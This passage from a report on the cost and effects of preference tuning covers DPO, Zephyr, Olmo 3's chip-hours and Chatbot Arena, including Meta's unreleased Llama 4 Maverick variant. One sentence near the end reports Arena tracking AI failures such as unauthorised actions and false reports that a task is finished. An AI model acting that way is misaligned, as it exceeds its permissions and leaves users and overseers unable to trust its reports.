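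AI labels also kept the cost down. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports a cost of about $0.0011 for each preference from GPT-4o and cites a price of $0.67 for one from a human annotator. At those prices, one preference for each of 64,000 prompts costs about $70 from GPT-4o and $43,000 from human annotators. Lambert's estimate for human judgements is higher. GPT-4 cost more in 2023 than GPT-4o did in 2025, but its labels were already much cheaper than human ones.

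*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, which the team considered the best base model of its size. For supervised fine-tuning, they used UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. A model trained on all of it made capitalisation errors and began answers with remarks about having no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 conversations. For DPO, they paired the highest-rated UltraFeedback answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random.

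Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips, or 32–64 chip-hours. At the earlier rate of $1.50 per chip-hour, a run cost $48–96, so one run of each stage cost perhaps $100–200 in total. This excludes failed attempts and the fees for GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers and ratings, which the makers of the two datasets had already paid. The main comparison was with Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had tuned with a great deal of human feedback.

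| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-Chat-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (GPT-4's rating, out of 10) | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval (wins against text-davinci-003, %) | 90.60 | 92.66 |
| MMLU (exam questions, %) | 61.44 | 69.83 |
| ARC (school science, %) | 62.03 | 67.32 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations, %) | 84.52 | 87.33 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, %) | 57.44 | 44.92 |

Zephyr won on MT-Bench and trailed on AlpacaEval by an amount within the margin of error. It lost on three of the four tests with fixed answers, by more than 8 points on MMLU. Its performance on MT-Bench was also more uneven than its average suggests. It was competitive with companies' closed models in several categories, but Tunstall and colleagues found it "much worse in math and coding".

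The chat scores overstate Zephyr's ability, because GPT-4 rated Zephyr's training pairs and also graded both chat tests. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Much of Zephyr's performance also came from the base model. Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Llama-2-Chat-70B.

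The team tested each stage separately, with one pass over each dataset.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, % |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered its scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Training it with DPO to prefer those answers over others raised its MT-Bench score, but its AlpacaEval score changed too little to distinguish from noise. The final model reached 90.60 on AlpacaEval only after three passes of DPO. DPO alone failed because the model never learned the format of a conversation. It answered and then kept printing the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next.

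Later experiments showed clearer gains in capability. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared public preference datasets under the same settings, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test, % correct | Before DPO | DPO on UltraFeedback | DPO on Tülu 3's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
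| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.5 | 71.6 | 80.4 |

Knowledge hardly changed, but mathematics and programming improved by amounts that depended on the data. The preference labels were also noisy. In most of these datasets, an independent reward model scored the preferred answer higher in only 70–80% of the pairs. Removing the other pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks by 1.5 points for UltraFeedback and 1.0 for Tülu 3's data. Some of the removed pairs probably contained two answers of nearly equal quality, for which no label would be reliable.

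### The compute of a preference-tuning run

Suppose a developer tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 300,000 pairs of answers, with 500 tokens in each answer, for a total of 300 million tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as before. The frozen copy takes only 2 because it processes the answers without being updated.

| Part of the run | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ |
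| Frozen copy | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) | 0.48 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | | 1.92 × 10¹⁹ |

Pretraining a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 37,500 times as much as the DPO run. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, the DPO run takes 43 chip-hours, or a little over five hours on a machine with eight chips, and costs $64. Processing the prompts would add somewhat to the time and cost.

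Actual runs are less efficient. Djuhera and colleagues report 11 hours for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 216 million tokens, using eight A100s. That is presumably the time for the whole machine, or 88 chip-hours, because a single A100 could not do that much arithmetic in 11 hours even at full speed. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) and *GAW-PO* (2026) give times for newer chips. The table prices these chips at $2 an hour, the rate that *Olmo 3* (2025) uses for Nvidia's H100, although the H200 usually costs more.

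| Model | Pairs | Chip-hours per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 8 billion | 300,000 | 43 (A100) | $64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3's preferences | about 270,000 | 88 (A100) | $132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3's preferences | 258,622 | 86 (H100) | $171 |
| Olmo 3 7B, part of the same data | about 209,000 | 40 (H200) | $80 |
| Qwen3 8B, UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 19 (H100) | $38 |

A developer usually needs more than one run, because DPO is sensitive to β and the learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues estimate that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the best settings would beat its pre-DPO version in 73% of comparisons. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. Good settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets. Those that worked well for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of the nine compared at 4 billion,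 and at 8 and 14 billion, the best settings for one dataset were the worst for another.

Trying nine combinations of settings on the Llama model took 771 H100-hours, or about $1,500. Developers can save some of this by stopping runs early, because the ranking of settings after 30% of a run was a fair guide to the final ranking. The best settings also depend on what developers want from the model. At 4 billion parameters, the learning rate with the best chat scores was a fifth of the one with the best scores on tests with fixed answers, so tuning for polish led to a different model than tuning for capability.

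Memory can be a bigger obstacle than chip-hours. In the usual setup, full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, while an A100 has at most 80. The frozen copy takes up additional memory. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes computing the copy's probabilities once and storing them, so that the copy can be removed from memory.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, save more. LoRA freezes each large matrix of parameters *W* and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

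*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many. Only the entries in *B* and *A* need the extra memory for training, so an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one chip. With the correction switched off, the same model can also serve as the frozen copy. Arithmetic falls by less, at most a third of the training FLOP, because every token and the error signal still pass through the whole network. Tunstall and colleagues trained all of Zephyr's parameters but expected LoRA to give similar results. Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA to make more than 1,000 runs affordable in their study of training budgets.

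### Learning from two weak models

By 2024, preference labels cost far more than training. The Tülu 3 team collected answers from 22 models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge them. The judging alone cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Using GPT-4o also made the recipe dependent on a frontier lab. Geng and colleagues asked whether the preferred answers have to be good, or only better than the rejected ones.

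Researchers removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models close to or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. Fine-tuning the stronger Llama 3.1 8B on the best remaining answers cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5.

A second experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. In both cases, DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers and past both of them. This explains how pairs of weak answers can improve a strong model, and how a small bias in the pairs can become a large fault.

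The main test started with Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and replaced its preference data. A small model wrote every preferred answer, an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, and no judge ranked them.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average after DPO | Student's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
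| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best of these sets matched the original data, and generating it took about 6% of the compute. Imitation again did harm, as the student's GSM8K score fell to 70.3 when it simply copied Llama 3.2 3B's answers (Geng and Lambert, 2026, *Research in the Wild*).

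Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so the faults the teachers share largely cancel, and the remaining signal points on average towards the right answer. The errors that don't cancel still build up, so training has to stop in time.

The "weak" teacher Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with the student on average, but it scored 63.1 on MATH compared with the student's 31.2, so some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from the teacher being better at it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen is clearer evidence that a weaker teacher can help. It was worse than the student at school mathematics, scoring 66.2 on GSM8K, but its answers still raised the student's score by almost 4 points.

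Widening the gap between the two answers improved the student only until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training on pairs in which an answer from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model was preferred to one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. The student became less likely to produce either answer, as in case B above. Both answers were much better than the student's own, so it was probably unlearning good behaviour.

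These results mean that a small developer no longer needs GPT-4o or a similar judge for preference tuning. The full recipe still depends on strong models, because the student had already been trained on answers by people and GPT-4o during supervised fine-tuning, and the small Qwen and Llama models were finished assistants from Alibaba and Meta. The dependence shifts from a paid service, which its owner can restrict, to models that anyone can download.

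### DPO in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

DPO spread quickly after Zephyr. Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, recalls that it took until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. He says Zephyr and Tülu 2 then "opened the floodgates" for post-training research. Two years later, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Olmo 3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 still used DPO or a close variant.

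Olmo 3 also adopted delta learning, but with a much stronger model for the preferred answers. Qwen3 32B wrote those, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Geng and Lambert describe problems that had not appeared in the original experiments, such as models introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The order of stages also mattered, since a version that was worse after supervised fine-tuning could end up much better after DPO.

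Reinforcement learning now plays the central role in training the most capable models. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so unlike reinforcement learning, it gives the model no feedback on the new mistakes it makes as it changes. That feedback does not always improve results. In *Tulu 3*, PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower. But Lambert thinks most labs now have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance, and calls DPO a path to a good model "but not to the best model". Researchers with smaller budgets still use DPO, and in October 2026 Mahadik and colleagues still described it as widely used.

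If DPO's β is too low, the model can drift until it breaks down. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama began to count upwards or repeat itself at the end of its answers, and the researchers had to raise β from 0.05 to 0.2. DPO also needs a model that already answers in roughly the right form. Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, most of the money was better spent on preference data, but skipping supervised fine-tuning entirely hurt results in mathematics. Using even a tenth of the examples for supervised fine-tuning improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

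## Chatbot Arena and the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

GPT-4 graded both chat tests on which Zephyr did well. Chatbot Arena, a website that the LMSYS group opened in April 2023, relies on votes from the public instead. Its ranking soon became one of the most widely quoted in the industry, which gave companies a reason to tune their models for it. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, with the score of a version it had not released. That version ranked second on the site, while the released version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

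### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The site chooses the pair, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes filtering out conversations that name a model or company. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The site has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9.2 million votes on 428 models.

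The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind reward models and DPO. If R_A and R_B are the scores of two models, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chiang and colleagues write the formula with *e* instead of 10 and leave out the 400, which only stretches the scale to resemble chess ratings. A one-point lead in a reward model's score corresponds to about 174 points on the chess-like scale. The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so it can rank two models through shared opponents even if they have never been compared directly.

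In mid-April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,439 points, and the version of Maverick that Meta advertised had 1,417. The formula gives Gemini a 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 53% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points would raise that to 64%, and a lead of 400 points would raise it to 91%.

Ranks exaggerate such differences. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores exceed its own by more than the margin of error, so several models can share a rank. Where scores are close together, a few points can move a model many places.

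Chatbot Arena still ranks the early chatbots. In November 2026, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA was 427th of 428, while Alpaca was 417th and Vicuna 394th, so cheap fine-tuning won votes. Llama-2-Chat-70B was 379th and Zephyr 400th, although Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench.

### Meta's two Mavericks

Meta released Maverick on the first weekend of April 2025. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, credited its Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version" in the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison preserved on his weblog. Testers soon noticed that this version was not the model they could download. Meta had labelled the experimental version as optimised for conversation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

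Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the released version to the site and changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

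Meta did not dispute the difference. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel, quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, called the entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top". In the interview, which Willison also quotes, he said the released model had no such tuning.

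The two versions of Maverick are close to a natural experiment on polish, because Meta tuned the same model in two ways and the same public judged both within weeks without knowing which was which. Arena's 2026 ranking without style corrections allows a rough estimate of the effect. The model listed there under Meta's Llama 4 licence, presumably the released Maverick, has 1,287 points, 130 fewer than the experimental version had. Scores drift as the site adds models and votes, but a gap of 130 would mean that voters preferred the experimental version about two times in three.

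Meta has not said how it trained the experimental version. The two versions may have differed in training data, amount of reinforcement learning or hidden instructions, and some of those differences could have affected capability too. Meta published weights only for the other version, so outsiders could not check whether the experimental one was better or worse at mathematics or programming.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The released version solved 73% of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Epoch's index and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard cover different models, but the released Maverick seems to have done better on tests than with Arena voters.

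### Correcting for length and formatting

The site's operators had known since at least 2024 that style affects votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds that A beats B became

(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength after the correction. Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is how much that difference affects votes. For length, *z* is the difference in tokens divided by the total, rescaled so that the four effects are comparable. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for much more in an answer of 40 than in one of 520.

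Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers also tend to have more formatting.

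| Model, August 2024 | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May version) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small, cheap models, had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place, and both fell well behind it. On difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th.

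After the Maverick episode, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji and tone. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer manner, rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. In the post's example of a very positive answer, a model is asked which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. It calls the question "delightful", adds emoji, and follows the name with several anecdotes about the actor and his dog. Emoji made almost no difference to votes once the regression included length, formatting and tone.

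These corrections can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it works through a problem step by step, and the regression cannot separate that benefit from the effect of length alone. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised experiments to measure the effects directly.

Automatic judges have the same weakness, as Zephyr's developers acknowledged. On AlpacaEval, developers could raise their scores just by making answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. They used it to calculate how often the model would win if that difference were zero. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, although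 the public votes behind Chatbot Arena's rankings also favour length.

### Private tests and access to data

Three weeks after Maverick's release, a group led by researchers at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, published a wider critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025). The paper analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that companies could test several unreleased variants under false names and publish only the best score. In the month before the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 variants on the main site. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

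Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, because the highest score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, and Arena stressed this about the identical pair in its reply.

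The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of about 50 points with 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points with 10. Arena objected that these figures depend on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants differ. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

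Arena's figure covers only the gain from luck, which more votes remove. But if the variants really differ, a company can find the one voters like best, and that gain remains as votes accumulate. Arena defends such testing as a way for companies to find their best models. For Maverick, luck was probably the smaller factor. If all 27 variants had been identical and their scores as uncertain as those of the two Cohere copies, the best would have scored about 20 points too high, far less than the estimated gap of 130.

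The critics also found unequal access to data. Companies that serve their own models to the site can record every prompt those models receive, while others may request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Much of this dispute is about definitions, since the 8.8% covers only models with openly published code and data. Adding the other open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%.

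To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on different data mixtures. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard, % | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

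Each run used about 166,000 examples. If these averaged 1,000 tokens, the computing would cost about $25 at the A100 rate used for the earlier cases. For that price, the win rate more than doubled, but the exam score did not improve. Arena replied that an AI judge on a fixed set of prompts is no substitute for live votes. That is a fair objection to calling the result a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena, but ArenaHard was designed to predict the site's rankings and does so closely.

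Familiar prompts may explain part of the gain. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Arena said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It promised to state this rule more clearly and to mark retired models. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit each developer to about three variants and to publish every score.

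### The case for votes

Chiang and colleagues built the site because tests with fixed answers miss much of what people use assistants for. An email or a piece of advice has no single correct version, and developers can train on a published test, knowingly or not. They found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. When LMSYS introduced style control, it wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". A clear layout saves the reader time, and a friendly tone may be part of what someone wants from a conversation.

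Arena's voters also have an advantage over the crowd workers who missed the errors of imitation models in 2023, because they write their own prompts and so know what they wanted and sometimes know the answer. But visitors who ask about something they don't know are no better placed to spot errors than those crowd workers were. The prompts also reflect who visits. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

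The votes therefore deserve more weight for some uses than for others. The experimental Maverick's style may have been a real improvement for many users of a chat assistant, but a company building the model into software, where no one reads the answers for enjoyment, would mostly have paid for extra tokens.

### Open-weight models on votes and on tests in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones in Arena's user votes. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,476 and cost about a ninth as much per task. The 51-point gap means voters would prefer the Google model 57% of the time.

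In Arena's ranking without style control, from around September, the best open-weight model was 20th, 33 points behind the leader. That model and two other open-weight models, one of them Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked above OpenAI's highest entry, which was 26th. An open-weight model also led for a time on web programming, where voters compare working pages. The Information reported in July that Kimi K3 had overtaken GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on Arena's coding leaderboard.

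Models rank differently on tests with checkable answers. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code (June 2026) scores 150, compared with 155 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) and 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026). The margins of error overlap, and the comparison is not quite even because OpenAI's Pro models use extra computation on each answer. It also predates Kimi K3. Still, OpenAI's models lead a strong open model on tests despite trailing several open models in votes, so a high rank among voters is poor evidence that an open model has caught up on hard problems.

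Votes also separate the strongest models less and less. In November, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. On everyday prompts, both probably give answers good enough that visitors choose by taste.

Arena has begun to measure other things. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a ranking in June 2026 that tracks models through longer tasks and records, for example, whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In October, it added an index of failures that a reader of the final answer could easily miss, including unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished.

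## Olmo 3: an open recipe with its costs counted

Meta has not said how it trained the experimental Maverick or what the training cost, and few companies publish such details. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. Its November 2025 release of Olmo 3 included the training data, the code, the models at each stage, and an account of the time and computing used. Several months later, a study with an author from the Olmo team gave the total chip-hours, including those spent on experiments before the final runs. These figures let us separate the computing needed to follow a recipe from the much larger amount needed to develop it.

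### The 32B Think model, stage by stage

Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes out its reasoning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the measured chip-hours (also called GPU-hours) for each stage. The table lists the chip-hours for 32B Think and their cost at $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100, the rate used in the *Olmo 3* paper.

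| Stage | Training material | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 1,050,287 | $2.1 million | 86.3% |
| Mid-training, two runs | 100 billion tokens each | 29,058 | $58,000 | 2.4% |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | 23,497 | $47,000 | 1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two runs | 2.25 million examples | 18,070 | $36,000 | 1.5% |
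| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 661 | $1,300 | 0.05% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | 95,900 | $192,000 | 7.9% |
| Total | | 1,217,473 | $2.4 million | 100% |
| Post-training only (last three stages) | | 114,631 | $229,000 | 9.4% |

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, selected set of texts. Here the set was rich in mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Mid-training raised the base model's average on mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7 and on programming tests from 29.8 to 39.7. Long-context training then prepared the model for texts of up to 65,000 tokens, but its mathematics average fell to 61.4.

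The mid-training data also included instructions and worked reasoning, which are typical post-training material. When the team left them out of a trial mix, the mathematics average was 43.1 instead of 48.7. The base model had therefore already been trained on some of what post-training usually teaches, so the table understates how much of the budget went to such material.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have brought the largest gain. The base model scored 42.9 on the MATH benchmark and the fine-tuned model scored 95.6, though the test conditions differed, since the fine-tuned model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Most of the training examples came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and many of the others came from DeepSeek-R1. This was distillation, so the $36,000 paid for transferring skills that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid to develop.

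The team tested the model again after each later stage. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
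| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval (an AI judge's preference, corrected for length) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO gave the most improvement for the money, adding 4.5 points in mathematics and 6.1 in programming for about $1,300. As in Geng and colleagues' experiments, the gain depended on pairing preferred answers with worse ones. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, more fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered the average score over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

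Reinforcement learning took 145 times as many chip-hours as DPO. Its largest gain was on IFBench, though the training prompts contained the same general kind of instruction as the test. Between DPO and Olmo 3.1, the model's score rose by 7.4 points on AIME, a mathematics test, and fell by 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

### How much of the cost was post-training

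The 9.4% share for post-training depends on which reinforcement learning run the measurement covers. The team describes a run of about 5 days for Olmo 3 and another 21 days on 224 chips for Olmo 3.1. The 95,900 chip-hours equal about 18 days on 224 chips, so the figure probably includes much of the longer run. Counting only 5 days on 224 chips would reduce the share to about 4%.

*Olmo 3* instead counts the cost by elapsed time on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Training and testing the first 32B Think took about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million. Post-training took 9 of those days, or 16%. This count includes evaluation, faults, idle chips, and fine-tuning at four learning rates, though the final model used only two of the results. A team that rents a cluster pays for all of these, so 16% is the more realistic share for its budget.

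An assistant that answers directly is much cheaper to train than one that reasons first. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, 32B Instruct took 7,128 chip-hours, or about $14,000, compared with 96,561 chip-hours for Think. Morrison and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to reinforcement learning. Think wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and its training processed 33 times as many tokens as Instruct's. Even with several chips generating attempts for every two that trained on them, the training chips spent about three-quarters of their time waiting.

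### Olmo since 2025

Olmo 3.1 replaced the first Olmo 3 32B Think within a month. Ai2's announcement of *Olmo 3* has an update dated 12 December 2025, and the model-testing company Artificial Analysis now directs readers of its page *Olmo 3 32B Think* to the newer version.

No later Olmo release appears to have replaced Olmo 3.1 as Ai2's large reasoning model. With Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, Ai2 tested an architecture that learns more from the same amount of data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five base models for research, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. In October, Ai2 released new software for training large mixtures of experts, which suggests it is preparing for bigger models.

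### Applying a recipe and finding one

The costs so far cover only applying a recipe the team had already chosen. To find that recipe, the team tried other datasets, settings and methods, and dropped most of them. Morrison and colleagues counted the costs of those experiments too, combined for all four Olmo 3 models.

| Stage | Final runs, chip-hours | Development, chip-hours | Development ÷ final |
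|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and long context | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 38.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 13.1 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 33.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 11.3 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 4.6 |

Development took 82% of all the chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, computing for the whole project cost about $16.7 million, including $3 million for the final runs. For the three post-training stages, development cost about $3.3 million, 12 times the $280,000 for the final runs. These totals exclude another 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, where the team generated training data on slower AMD chips.

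Lambert, who worked on post-training for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, writes in Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues* that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. The ratio of 12 is near the bottom of that range. For Tülu 3, he recalls "on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations" on models with about 7 billion parameters.

Lambert's range is an experienced developer's rule of thumb. His count for Tülu 3 combines evaluations with experiments, so the number of training runs could be much lower. The Olmo 3 figures are stronger evidence because they come from recorded chip-hours. However, they describe one institute with a large cluster, and a team with fewer chips might have tried fewer ideas.

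The ratio also depends on model size. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Running the same experiments on the larger model would have cost several times as much.

Companies also appear to spend most of their research computing on development. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. By that estimate, development would cost about 3 to 9 times as much as the final runs, a range that includes Olmo 3's overall ratio of 4.6.

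### What a published recipe saves
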